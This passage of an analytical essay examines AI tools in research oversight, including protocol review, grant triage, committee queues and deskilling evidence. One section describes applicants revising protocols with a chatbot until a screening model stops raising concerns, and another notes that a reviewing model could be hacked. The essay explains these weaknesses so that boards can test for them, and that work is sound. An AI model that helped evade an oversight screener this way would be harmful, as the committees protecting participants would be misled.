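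The committee's office or a librarian should therefore run its own search instead of relying on the applicant's, and treat an empty result as inconclusive. It could check for duplicated work at the same time. *Large Language Models in Preclinical Spine Research* proposes using models to gather what researchers have already tested and where results conflict, so that laboratories can avoid redundant experiments. Members don't have to check for duplication now, so even an imperfect check would be an improvement.

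The effect of a better search depends on the law. In the European Union, researchers must use an available alternative, so finding one can change the study, whereas in the United States they must consider it but may still use animals. Pippin and colleagues say that researchers don't have to consider alternatives for species outside the Animal Welfare Act, which include rats bred for research. The University of Mississippi notes that Public Health Service policy also requires committees to check that researchers considered alternatives, so for the rats in this example, whether researchers must consider alternatives may depend on who pays for the study.

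Researchers could measure the benefit by comparing a model with a librarian, as in the test suggested for drug risks, and having specialists rate each list of alternatives without knowing its source.

### Does AI's usefulness end at boilerplate?

Hosseini and colleagues accept that AI could write standard language about protecting a particular animal and improve a document's formatting, but believe its "utility ends there" for animal committees. Later in the paper, they also accept its use in supporting routine administrative tasks.

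The Pittsburgh results suggest that this limit is too strict. A wrong pain category affects how staff treat an animal, so finding one is more than a formatting check, even if this kind of error was difficult for the models. Most of the models' flags were also correct. The Pittsburgh team used the models to screen for common errors and left the deeper problems to people, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model would handle those problems. Hosseini and colleagues nonetheless interpret the results as evidence that AI can't match the depth of an ethical review.

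Hosseini and colleagues make a stronger case about welfare, arguing that AI can't judge whether a humane endpoint is appropriate, whether a species has suitable enrichment in its housing, or how several major operations would affect one animal. They cite no test of these abilities, but the endpoints in Berce's study support their claim for 2023 models. A committee has good reason to leave such questions to its veterinarian until someone tests newer models on them. It can reasonably try a model for error checks and literature searches, on a system secure enough for files that identify staff and animal rooms.

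### Why biosafety depends on the room

A biosafety committee has to judge an experiment together with the place where it will happen, because the same plan can suit one institution and not another. The committee considers the facilities, safety equipment, staff training and supervision, and the plan for spills and other incidents. A submission describes these only in part. For example, a researcher might write that staff will work in a safety cabinet but omit that the cabinet is overdue for testing, or that new students use it unsupervised in the evenings.

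Hosseini and colleagues conclude that AI can't fully assess these risks, and that an algorithm's formulaic approach would leave out key parts of the review. This is probably right for a model that sees only the submission. But some of the missing information is in the university's records, and an assistant with access to them could check whether the biosafety cabinet passed its last test and whether everyone named in the protocol has current training. It couldn't tell whether they follow that training when they're busy, which a committee member can visit the laboratory to ask about.

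Models seem to know a great deal about laboratory virology. Hosseini and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which models solved problems with laboratory procedures, sometimes better than experienced microbiologists. One of these is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) by Götting and colleagues, a set of questions that includes images as well as text. But a biosafety reviewer often has to discover which facts are missing, whereas a test question normally contains the facts needed to answer it. A model that knows how a type of procedure usually goes wrong could still suggest questions for the committee to ask the laboratory.

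Language models could also make a committee's work harder. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI lets a novice draft an application to modify a microbe without the experience to recognise the danger. A fluent application can hide that inexperience, and members may discover it only by talking to the people who will do the work.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that AI could find similar past projects, so that the committee treats like cases alike, and that a validated tool could compare a proposed genetic change with published results. Both tasks rely mainly on documents, which suits a language model. A person would still have to decide whether the earlier laboratory was similar enough to the present one for the comparison to be useful.

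Automated laboratories may put more of the necessary information in writing, because a robot needs explicit instructions. Gault describes a hackathon prototype that screens protocols for cloud laboratories, with an optional check by a language model. It reports missing information and sends each submission to a suitable type of review. Gault presents it as early triage, with the verdict left to others, and notes that the facility's suitability for the work still matters. For laboratories run by AI, Hosseini and colleagues also worry that a reviewing model could be biased in favour of other automated systems or be hacked.

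Hosseini and colleagues cite no study that tested AI on submissions to a biosafety committee, and they give no figure to compare with Pittsburgh's 80%. The aims they quote from NIH's modernisation of biosafety oversight, keeping pace with new risks and meeting the needs of research, don't mention AI. But a poor tool could do more harm under NIH's draft policy, which would let one member approve several lower-risk classes of experiment. If that member relied on an assistant's summary that left out a hazard, the rest of the committee might never learn of it. Before using an assistant for those experiments, a committee could run it on old submissions and compare the concerns it raises with what members found on laboratory visits.

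## What happens when proposals arrive faster than a committee can read them?

The few public figures from IRBs don't show a surge in protocols so far, even though a language model can turn a page of notes into a full protocol in minutes. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs, where most reviews are exempt, received 9% more applications in fiscal year 2026. At New York's Icahn School of Medicine, first-time approvals fell from 169 in 2024 to 150 in 2025 for full-board studies, and from 828 to 773 for expedited ones, according to Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2025 Annual Dashboard Report*. Approvals also fall when reviews slow down, so they are only a rough guide to how many studies were submitted.

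Figures from two universities can't answer the question for a whole country, and these exclude animal and biosafety committees. Seah told Kusterbeck that research volume is growing at many boards' institutions, and even a small rise could cause long delays where staff are already stretched.

### Preprints and grant applications

The clearest surge has been at arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. The papers from September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers.

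On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out a longer-term policy. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, notes that rejected papers count towards it and that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. October's submissions still rose by about 4%, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short for a fair test, and the rise might have been larger without the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in a large collaboration can take turns. It also has no effect on someone who used to post one paper a year and now posts one a month.

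NIH introduced a similar limit for grant applications a year earlier. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Under the policy in NIH (2025), each may submit up to six a year, and NIH won't treat an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own idea. NIH expects the limit to affect relatively few researchers. The limit should therefore stop the extreme cases but do little about growth spread across thousands of people.

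Such growth seems common. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%.

The size of the increase in applications can depend heavily on how a funder counts them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, reported that the number it assessed had doubled in seven years, from 15,436 to 30,550 (UKRI, 2025). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* puts the rise at more than 80% over seven years. UKRI has since revised its figures to exclude some ineligible applications and the programmes it manages for other bodies. Its *Statistical Publication*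 now shows a 35% rise between 2019–20 and 2025–26, from 17,925 to 24,172. The number assessed fell by about a third in the last two of those years, when UKRI paused some funding opportunities.

AI is probably only part of the reason proposals are arriving faster. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) notes that money has become tighter and that researchers are under more pressure to win the grants that remain. A researcher whose first application fails may send two more, whether or not they use a chatbot.

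Funders may also have protected oversight committees from much of this growth. In UKRI's older figures, applications assessed doubled but awards rose by only 3%. Most of the extra proposals won no money, and an unfunded clinical trial rarely reaches a committee. The geriatrician could generate protocols for ten sleep trials in a day but would still need staff, a supply of the drug and 200 patients for each trial.

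### When an AI system designs the experiments

That protection is much weaker for online studies, which cost little and which AI systems can now design and largely run. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Virtuous Machines, a system built by the Australian company Explore Science. It proposes a hypothesis, designs the study, sets up recruitment, analyses the data and writes the paper. Each project took an average of 17 hours of processing and cost about $114. Paying the participants in the one experiment it ran cost about $4,500 more.

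People kept control of the steps that affected participants. The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee approved the studies, and the system could use only the tools the approval covered: a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire about mental imagery. The system could have launched the experiment itself, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two experimenters then monitored messages from the 288 participants. The system produced three studies from this one dataset, although it had calculated that the third needed 566 people.

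In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues at Stanford (2026) let AI agents launch experiments themselves. The agents developed theories about why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others, chose sequences to test, built the web pages and recruited people through Prolific, an online participant platform. They ran nine experiments with 40 participants each, and data collection took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment. All nine ran under a single IRB protocol. The researchers gave the agents a strict template, and the software automatically added the consent form.

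The Stanford agents worked in series of three experiments, each building on the last, and separate approvals would have made this almost pointless. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports that 75% of exempt reviews at the university's medical campus finished within 17 days in the third quarter of 2026. With a 17-day review before each experiment, a series would have required 51 days of waiting for less than two and a half hours of data collection.

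A single approval makes sense here because the risk hardly depends on which coin flips a person sees. It would make much less sense for a system that writes stories about violence and measures how upset readers become, since the choice of story would determine the harm. A committee that approves a whole class of studies therefore has to decide what the system may change. It might let the agents vary the sequences and the number of questions, but require a new review before they recruit children, change the payment or collect health information. Prystawski and colleagues give the number of their protocol but not its terms, so another board can't copy its limits.

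### How delays grow

Suppose an IRB can review 50 protocols a month. If submissions arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average time that a protocol spends with the board:

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

μ is the number of protocols the board can review in a month, and λ is the number that arrive. The result is in months and includes both the wait and the review. The formula works only while λ is smaller than μ.

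| Arrivals per month | Mean time with the board |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.2 days |
| 40 | 3 days |
| 45 | 6 days |
| 49 | 30 days |
| 55 | No stable average: the backlog grows by 5 a month |

At 49 arrivals the board still has enough capacity on average, but the mean time is ten times as long as at 40. A board with little spare capacity can't catch up quickly after a busy week or a difficult protocol, and it can't save unused hours from a quiet week. At 55 arrivals, 60 protocols would be waiting after a year, which is more than a month's work.

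The model treats the board as a single reviewer who takes protocols in order. Real boards meet on fixed dates and wait for researchers to answer questions, so their reviews take longer. The main result still applies to them. Delays grow slowly while a board has spare capacity, then very quickly as that capacity runs out.

The same increase can therefore be harmless in one office and serious in another. With a 9% rise like the one at UCCS, turnaround at an office that receives 40 protocols a month would go from 3 days to just under 5. At an office that receives 45, it would go from 6 days to about a month.

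An office can also fall behind when its average load over the year is below its capacity. Brigham Young University's *IRB Metrics* shows that submissions to the university's board tend to peak in March, April and September. Suppose an office can review 50 protocols a month and receives 60 in each of those months and 40 in each of the others. It receives an average of only 45 a month, but by the end of April it has a backlog of 20, which it doesn't clear until the end of June.

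### How much time would AI have to save?

If volume grows to *k* times its old level and the committee has the same people, the human time spent on each protocol has to fall to 1/*k* of what it was. The share that has to go is 1 − 1/*k*. Applied to the increases described above, this gives:

| Growth in volume | Share of human time per protocol that must go |
|---|---|
| 9% (UCCS, one year) | 8% |
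| 57% (average of 12 funders, three years) | 36% |
| 96% (arXiv, two years) | 49% |
| 142% (Marie Curie fellowships, three years) | 59% |
| Tenfold | 90% |

Suppose clerical work takes a quarter of the time, and a review assistant removes all of it. Each protocol then needs three-quarters of the time it did before, so capacity rises by a third, from 50 a month to about 67. That would cover roughly three years of growth at the UCCS rate, but not the 57% increase that funders have seen. If checking the assistant's work uses a third of the time saved, capacity rises by a fifth, to 60.

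Even this assumes that the time is saved at the slowest step. Staff do most of the clerical work, while members do most of the reading and all of the voting. If protocols are waiting for a place on the agenda of a monthly meeting, a faster check for missing forms will put them in that queue sooner but won't get them reviewed sooner. An office should find out where its protocols are delayed before it buys anything.

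To keep up with a tenfold increase in proposals, a committee would have to spend 90% less time on each one. Clerical help could not save that much, so members would have to give up most of the reading and discussion that now go into a decision. Changing which studies need individual review would make more sense than pretending that members were still reviewing all of them.

### What each response gives up

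| Response | How it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit submissions per researcher | Fewer arrive | Good studies from productive researchers and large groups |
| Charge a fee | Fewer arrive, and the office earns money | Studies by students and others without grants |
| Add staff or use an outside board | Capacity rises | Money and, with an outside board, some local knowledge |
| Return incomplete submissions | Members read fewer unfinished protocols | Help for inexperienced applicants |
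| Use AI triage | People read fewer weak proposals in full | Some good proposals that the tool misjudges |
| Approve a class of studies at once | One review covers many studies | A separate look at each study |

Submission limits suit a preprint server better than an oversight committee. A researcher who has reached arXiv's limit can post the paper next month or put it on another website, but one who has reached a committee's limit can't legally start the study. Researchers might also combine three studies in one long protocol, leaving the committee with just as much to read. At UCCS, students lead 338 of the 728 active protocols, so a limit on each supervisor would mostly affect students.

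Avasthi objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to the hours its moderators can spare. This is a good argument about papers, which readers can ignore, but a much weaker one about research on people, which requires approval so that nobody starts until others have had time to think about the risks.

UKRI spreads the work more widely. Its *Demand management for funding applications* describes the volume of applications as a responsibility shared by the funder, universities and applicants. *Improving the funding service* lists eight measures that UKRI will combine in different ways for different calls. UKRI is under pressure to go faster, because it took a median of 195 days to process applicant-led proposals in 2025–26 and now aims for 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. A university could similarly have departments read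 their own protocols before the IRB does, though this would move some of the work to busy colleagues rather than remove it.

The queue formula is a strong argument for hiring. If a board that receives 49 protocols a month raises its capacity by 10%, from 50 to 55, the mean time falls from 30 days to 5. The same money would save much less time at a board that receives 25 a month. Hiring is also the only response in the table that reduces neither the number of studies nor the attention each one gets.

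An institution can also pay an independent board to review some of its studies. IFP, a US think tank, points out that these boards compete on speed while following the same regulations as institutional boards. It argues that they are less exposed to pressure from a university's leaders or powerful researchers, and that a board that reviews hundreds of similar trials learns their usual problems. These are real advantages, but an independent board also faces pressure because it depends on its clients for income.

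Returning incomplete submissions takes little effort, and many offices already hold them back. According to *Some IRBs Expand Their Purview to Consider Scientific Merit*, protocols often lack documentation of the board that will monitor safety data, proof that staff have completed their training, or the right request for a waiver of consent. Several of the tools for applicants point out these gaps before submission, which saves everyone time.

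Checking forms for completeness used to help the committee's office find gaps in planning. Researchers who hadn't planned how to monitor safety would often leave that part of the form blank, so the office knew where to look. A language model can fill that part with a plausible paragraph in seconds, so the office will probably see fewer incomplete forms, even though some of the plans will be no more complete than before.

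### How "la Caixa" screens grant proposals

AI triage can go badly wrong if people get involved too late. In September 2026, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that CRANE, a UKRI-supported research network, had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before anyone read them. After academics criticised this, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The network then had to do the reading it had tried to avoid, and applicants trusted it less.

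*AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, by Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, screens applications to a health research programme. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and recently funded 6.7% of them. About 200 experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and the foundation wanted to spare them the ones with almost no chance of being funded.

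It trained three small language models on the full text of earlier proposals and their scores, without personal details about the applicants. Each model places a new proposal in a top, middle or bottom class, and in 2023 the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The software flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to the experts like any other. Proposals that the models pass don't need this check, because they all get a full review.

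In 2022 the foundation ran the system in the background while all the proposals went through the normal process. The next year it used the system for real.

| | 2022 | 2023 (real use) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by the human checkers | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86 (would have been) | 63 |

The human checkers rescued about a quarter of the flagged proposals in the first year and more than a third in the second. None of the 65 rescued proposals won funding, and only one reached the final interviews. Even so, rescuing too many proposals is less harmful than rescuing too few, because an extra proposal takes the experts a little time, but a missed one could end a good project.

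The background test found one such project. All three models flagged it and both human checkers agreed to remove it, but it won a grant in the normal process. If the programme funded about 30 projects that year, the system would have removed one of them. The checkers also rejected a second project that went on to win, but the models hadn't flagged it, so in real use it would have gone to the experts. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that both projects were very different from those that usually succeed. The models rely on statistical similarity to earlier proposals, so they can flag a good idea because it is unusual.

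They also suggest that the human checkers may have agreed to remove the flagged project because agreeing with the software is easier than justifying a different decision. The checkers wondered whether they should know which proposals the models had flagged. The foundation replied that hiding this would force them to do full reviews, which would defeat the purpose. Instead, it reminds them that wrongly rejecting a proposal is a worse mistake than wrongly passing one.

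In real use, the foundation can no longer find the system's mistakes this way. The experts never saw the 63 proposals that the system removed in 2023, so nobody knows whether any would have won. The foundation also plans to retrain the models every year and to count removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, although no expert has scored them, so one mistaken removal could make the next more likely. Sending a random tenth of the flagged proposals for full review would add about ten reviews a year and would show how often the models are wrong.

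Removing 63 of 493 proposals cut the experts' load by only about 13%, before subtracting the time spent on checking. Many of the checkers doubted that this was worthwhile for a programme of this size. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation answered that a short check takes much less effort than a full review and has decided to keep using the system.

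An oversight committee could copy part of this design. A tool could identify submissions that aren't ready, a staff member could confirm the problem, and the office could send them back with an explanation. Every other submission would get the usual review. If an applicant fooled the tool, the committee would lose some reading time, but no participant would be at greater risk. Using the tool to shorten reviews would be far more dangerous, because a committee's mistake can get someone hurt, whereas a funder's wastes money or loses a good project.

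### When AI writes and AI screens

UKRI expects that generative AI might help with both writing and reviewing grant applications, and it has opened up data on up to 2,000 proposals to explore whether AI could ease reviewers' work. Oversight committees could likewise see one model draft a protocol and another check it.

Two models are less useful as a check on each other if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose a drafting model leaves a known risk out of 10 protocols in every 100, and a screening model misses 20% of such gaps. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the screener catches eight of the gaps, and two incomplete protocols reach the board. If the screener misses every risk that the drafter misses, all ten reach the board. An ordinary test would show the same recall for the screener in both cases, unless the test included protocols written by a language model.

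Most language models learn from much of the same public text, so some overlap is likely. Using several models doesn't fully solve this. Two of the three models at "la Caixa" are versions of the same model, and all three learned from the same past proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. Giving the screener information the drafter didn't have, such as the drug's full safety file, would probably help more than adding a fourth model.

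Prystawski and colleagues warn that if scientists consider only the theories that the same few AI agents propose, they may overlook good alternatives those agents are unlikely to think of. For a committee, this could mean receiving more and more protocols with the same design and weakness. Members who read them one after another might start to take the weakness for standard practice.

Applicants can also learn to write for the screener. If the geriatrician has access to the board's tool, or to a similar model, they can ask a chatbot to revise the protocol until the tool stops raising concerns. Suppose the tool checks whether the protocol explains how the team will respond to falls. This sentence might satisfy it:

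"The team will monitor all participants closely and respond appropriately to any adverse event."

The answer mentions monitoring and a response but gives no method. A useful answer would specify that a nurse will phone each participant every Monday, and that anyone who falls twice will stop taking the drug. But these details give the tool more to flag. The schedule may not match the one on page 12, or the consent form may omit the phone calls. An applicant who only wants fewer comments would therefore learn to write vague answers.

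The "la Caixa" pilot showed how a score can mislead an applicant. To explain the models' results, the developers removed one section of a proposal at a time and recalculated the score. One proposal scored higher without its section on ethical and social issues. That section may have been poor, and the sensible response would be to improve it, but an applicant who saw only the score could raise it by deleting the section instead.

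A board can test its own tool for this problem by taking ten good protocols, replacing each concrete procedure with a general sentence like the one about adverse events, and running both versions. If the vague versions get as few comments as the originals, the tool isn't detecting the missing detail. The board can also make vagueness harder by requiring applicants to state on the form who will act, when, and at what point the study will stop. A model can invent these answers too, but members can then check them, for example by phoning the nurse named in the protocol.

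## Does AI assistance weaken the judgement a committee exists to provide?

Nobody phones the nurse named in a protocol without first reading it closely enough to have a doubt. Hosseini and colleagues worry that AI assistance will discourage this kind of reading. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want boards to use the technology, but they share the worry. They expect that some members will think less deeply about a study if they believe an AI system has already done most of the work. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

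1. A committee's approval has value because accountable people with different backgrounds have thought about the study.
2. A machine's summary or verdict changes what those people read and think.
3. People who use such a tool repeatedly get worse at the work without it.
4. A committee can therefore go on approving studies, with a proper quorum and proper minutes, after most of the thinking has stopped.

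AI assistance could weaken a committee's judgement even if no member lost any skill. Members might stop thinking protocols through for themselves in their first week with a new tool, then start again as soon as it was switched off. Loss of skill matters because it would make the change hard to reverse.

### Is the value in the discussion or in the result?

Suppose the geriatrician's hospital could have either its IRB or a model review its trials. Out of every 10,000 people who join approved studies, 10 would suffer a serious injury that a better review would have prevented if the IRB decided, and 6 would if the model did. Anyone who still prefers the IRB has to explain what its discussions provide that is worth four more injuries. The Conversation's *AI could transform ethics committees* puts results first, arguing that committees should explore and use any tool that helps them reach better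 ethical decisions.

One answer is accountability. Participants take risks largely for other people's benefit, so if something goes wrong, somebody who could have decided differently should have to explain the decision. Hosseini and colleagues point out that people make mistakes within a framework of professional norms and responsibilities, while an AI tool has no legal or moral standing. In an interview about the essay by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah says that people should talk about relying on AI rather than trusting it until it can answer for its output as a person can. The law is also unsettled. Seah suggests starting from a published table of doctors' potential liability for using clinical AI, but says that it doesn't apply neatly to an IRB.

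Another answer is that the number of injuries includes only people in trials. The model might have reached 6 by keeping everyone over 80 out of drug trials. Doctors would then have to prescribe sleep drugs to 85-year-olds without evidence from people of that age, and some of those patients would fall at home, uncounted. Whether this is a better result depends on how much weight to give trial participants and how much to give later patients. A board exists partly to decide that, so the claim that the model protects people better can't settle who should decide.

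This answer is stronger for some studies than for others. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that biomedical risks, such as the known side effects of a drug, are often measurable, while the risks of social research, such as damage to a participant's reputation, are often more subjective. They expect boards to reach different decisions on the subjective questions.

The discussion is also valuable because it includes local members. Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI can't replace the community members on a biosafety committee. Someone who lives near the laboratory may know less virology than the other members or a chatbot, but would have to live with the consequences of a leak.

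These arguments would be more convincing if committees explained their decisions better. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that many boards appear to deliberate in secret and send researchers letters that give too little of their reasoning. A participant injured in a trial would get little accountability from a discussion that left no record of its reasons.

The first premise is right about value judgements and mostly wrong about technical ones. If the board misses a tenfold error in the dose, its members' thoughtful discussion of the trial does not protect the participant from it. A board that refused a reliable dose checker to maintain its pharmacist's skills would be putting participants at risk for the pharmacist's benefit. This argument does not apply to deciding how many falls are acceptable.

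### What happens when a machine answers first?

Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a trial that compared a committee's decisions with and without AI. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors using AI to make diagnoses and based the main findings on nine of them. Sánchez chose the studies alone, so the selection may be uneven, but the differences between their results are still useful.

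Some studies support the worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough or to overlook what it didn't flag. Doctors reading scans were much less accurate when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez treats these results as early signals because they come from single studies or from designs with serious limits.

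The missed cancers are the closest parallel to a committee's problem. A false alarm at least makes somebody look at the page, but if a review assistant reports no concerns about the sleep trial's safety plan, members have no reason to open that section.

A randomised trial of physicians working through written cases that required open-ended diagnosis had a different result. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Over-reliance can't explain this result, because the physicians would have scored far higher if they had simply copied GPT-4's answers.

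People can therefore follow bad advice and ignore good advice, and a committee could do both. Reviewing a protocol is also more like open-ended diagnosis than finding a tumour on a scan, since a reviewer has to combine facts from many pages and decide what they mean. But this was a single trial of an older model, using written cases.

AI can also improve people's work. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two doctors. With AI support, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The rate of cancers appearing between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

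The second premise is therefore too weak. An assistant probably changes what members read and think, but the conclusion follows only if the change is for the worse. The MASAI researchers could tell whether it was, because missed cancers eventually show up, but a committee seldom gets such feedback.

### Why a shared summary is riskier for a committee

Unlike doctors reading scans, committee members usually have days to read a protocol, and they discuss it with one another. Discussion allows one member to correct another's mistake, but only if somebody has noticed the problem.

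Suppose the sleep trial has no plan for participants who live alone and fall at night. Three members read the protocol, and each has a 40% chance of noticing. If they read independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Now suppose all three start with an AI summary that says the team will "monitor participants for falls". They assume the point is covered, and each one's chance of noticing the gap drops to 10%. The chance that anybody raises it at the meeting falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³). If only one of the three reads the summary first, the chance is 68%, so most of the harm comes from giving everybody the same summary.

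The percentages are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Having members with varied backgrounds is useful largely because they notice different things. A pharmacist and a retired teacher who read the same 400-page submission will probably pick out different passages. If they read the same one-page summary, they have much less to disagree about.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, forbids its grant reviewers to use an AI summary as a substitute for reading the whole proposal (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). The ban applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and leaks nothing, because the ERC considers understanding the whole proposal a core part of the reviewer's job. Reviewers may still use AI to look up the topic or correct the grammar of their reports.

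The ERC offers this as a principle and cites no experiment, but the principle is sensible because choosing what to leave out of a summary already means judging what matters. The experience at "la Caixa", where the human checkers may have found it easier to agree with the software, gives it a little practical support.

Hosseini and colleagues use examples from journals to warn that human involvement doesn't guarantee quality. Editors, reviewers and copyeditors all handled a paper with an absurd AI-generated picture of a rat before the journal retracted it, and *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 papers. These cases show that people can let bad AI output through, but not that AI assistance made the reviewers worse, since careless peer review existed long before chatbots.

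Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Sánchez uses the idea to describe two ways of working with AI. In one, doctors form their own hypotheses first and treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. In the other, the output anchors their judgement, and they settle any disagreement by deferring to it. Sánchez presents this as a framework rather than a finding. It fits the case for running an assistant after members have read the protocol, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

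### When do people and a tool catch more together?

Suppose a set of protocols contains 100 flaws that everyone would recognise once somebody pointed them out. Reviewers working alone catch 70, and the tool alone catches 80. If the two miss flaws independently, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, so together they catch 94.

That figure assumes that reviewers read as carefully as they would without the tool. If they accept all its correct flags but catch only a share *q* of the flaws it missed, the total is:

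flaws caught = 80 + 20*q*

| How the reviewers work | Flaws caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70 |
| With the tool, still reading everything carefully (*q* = 0.7) | 94 |
| With the tool, reading half as effectively (*q* = 0.35) | 87 |
| With the tool, checking nothing it cleared (*q* = 0) | 80 |

In the last row, the hospital would catch just as many flaws without the reviewers. Their names would still appear in the minutes, and an auditor who looked only at the paperwork might see nothing wrong.

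The same row also presents a problem for critics of AI. For flaws of this kind, a committee that accepted the tool's output without further review would catch 80, while one working without the tool would catch 70, so full deference would protect participants better than having no tool. It would still miss the 14 additional flaws that careful reviewers would have found.

This depends on the tool being better than the people. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the rules to check, it found 63% of the violations in their test. Reviewers who deferred completely to a tool like that would catch 63 of 100 flaws instead of 70. To get back to 70, they would have to catch at least 7 of the 37 it missed, or 19%. Few committees know their own catch rate, and those that don't can't tell whether it is safe to review less carefully.

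The 94% is probably too high as well, because some flaws are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, and the reviewers catch 95% of these and the tool 98%. The other half are hard, and the reviewers catch 45% and the tool 62%. The averages are still 70% and 80%, but together the reviewers and the tool catch nearly all the easy flaws and only 79% of the hard ones, or about 90% overall. If the tool caught every flaw that the reviewers caught, the total would be 80% however carefully the reviewers read.

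This arithmetic doesn't apply to the board's main decision, which is whether half an hour more sleep justifies two extra falls. That is a value judgement rather than a flaw to catch, so a tool has no accuracy rate on such questions.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues carried out the study at four centres in Poland, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it in only some procedures. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

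Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, P = .009). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years' experience.

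The study has several limits. It was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Women, who are less likely to have adenomas, made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second, which would tend to hide a decline. More patients in the second group had sedation. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so the doctors may have been working faster. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

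Detection was also low with AI, at 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is below the earlier rate of 28.4%, which is odd because trials usually find that AI raises detection. Either the doctors' loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else at the centres had changed.

A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection in the procedures without AI held steady after the system was introduced. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, gives the follow-up as three years and notes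 that all the patients came from one centre, none of the doctors were classed as beginners, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

These two studies leave the question open even for colonoscopy. Reading comprehension is closer to what committee members do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 85 people had AI help with reading comprehension problems and 83 did not. The researchers removed the AI for the last three problems. Those who had used it solved 76% of these, compared with 89% in the other group, and they skipped more. Earlier experiments with mathematics gave similar results.

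This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but not of a lasting loss of skill. People who have just lost a helper may give up because the work suddenly feels tedious, and they might recover by the next day. Even a short-term effect could matter to a committee. If an assistant checked the first ten sections of a protocol and left the last one, on risks and benefits, to the members, they would face the hardest part just when they had stopped making an effort.

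A pharmacist who sits on an IRB once a month keeps most of the relevant skill by working as a pharmacist, so using an AI tool on the board would be unlikely to erode it. The staff who check submissions every day are more like the Polish doctors, because the tool takes over the work that keeps them in practice.

New members may lose the most from AI assistance. They learn partly by missing problems in a protocol and then hearing more experienced colleagues raise them at the meeting. If an assistant lists the issues before anyone reads the protocol, new members never find out what they would have missed. Neither colonoscopy study provides evidence on this, because neither followed people who were still learning.

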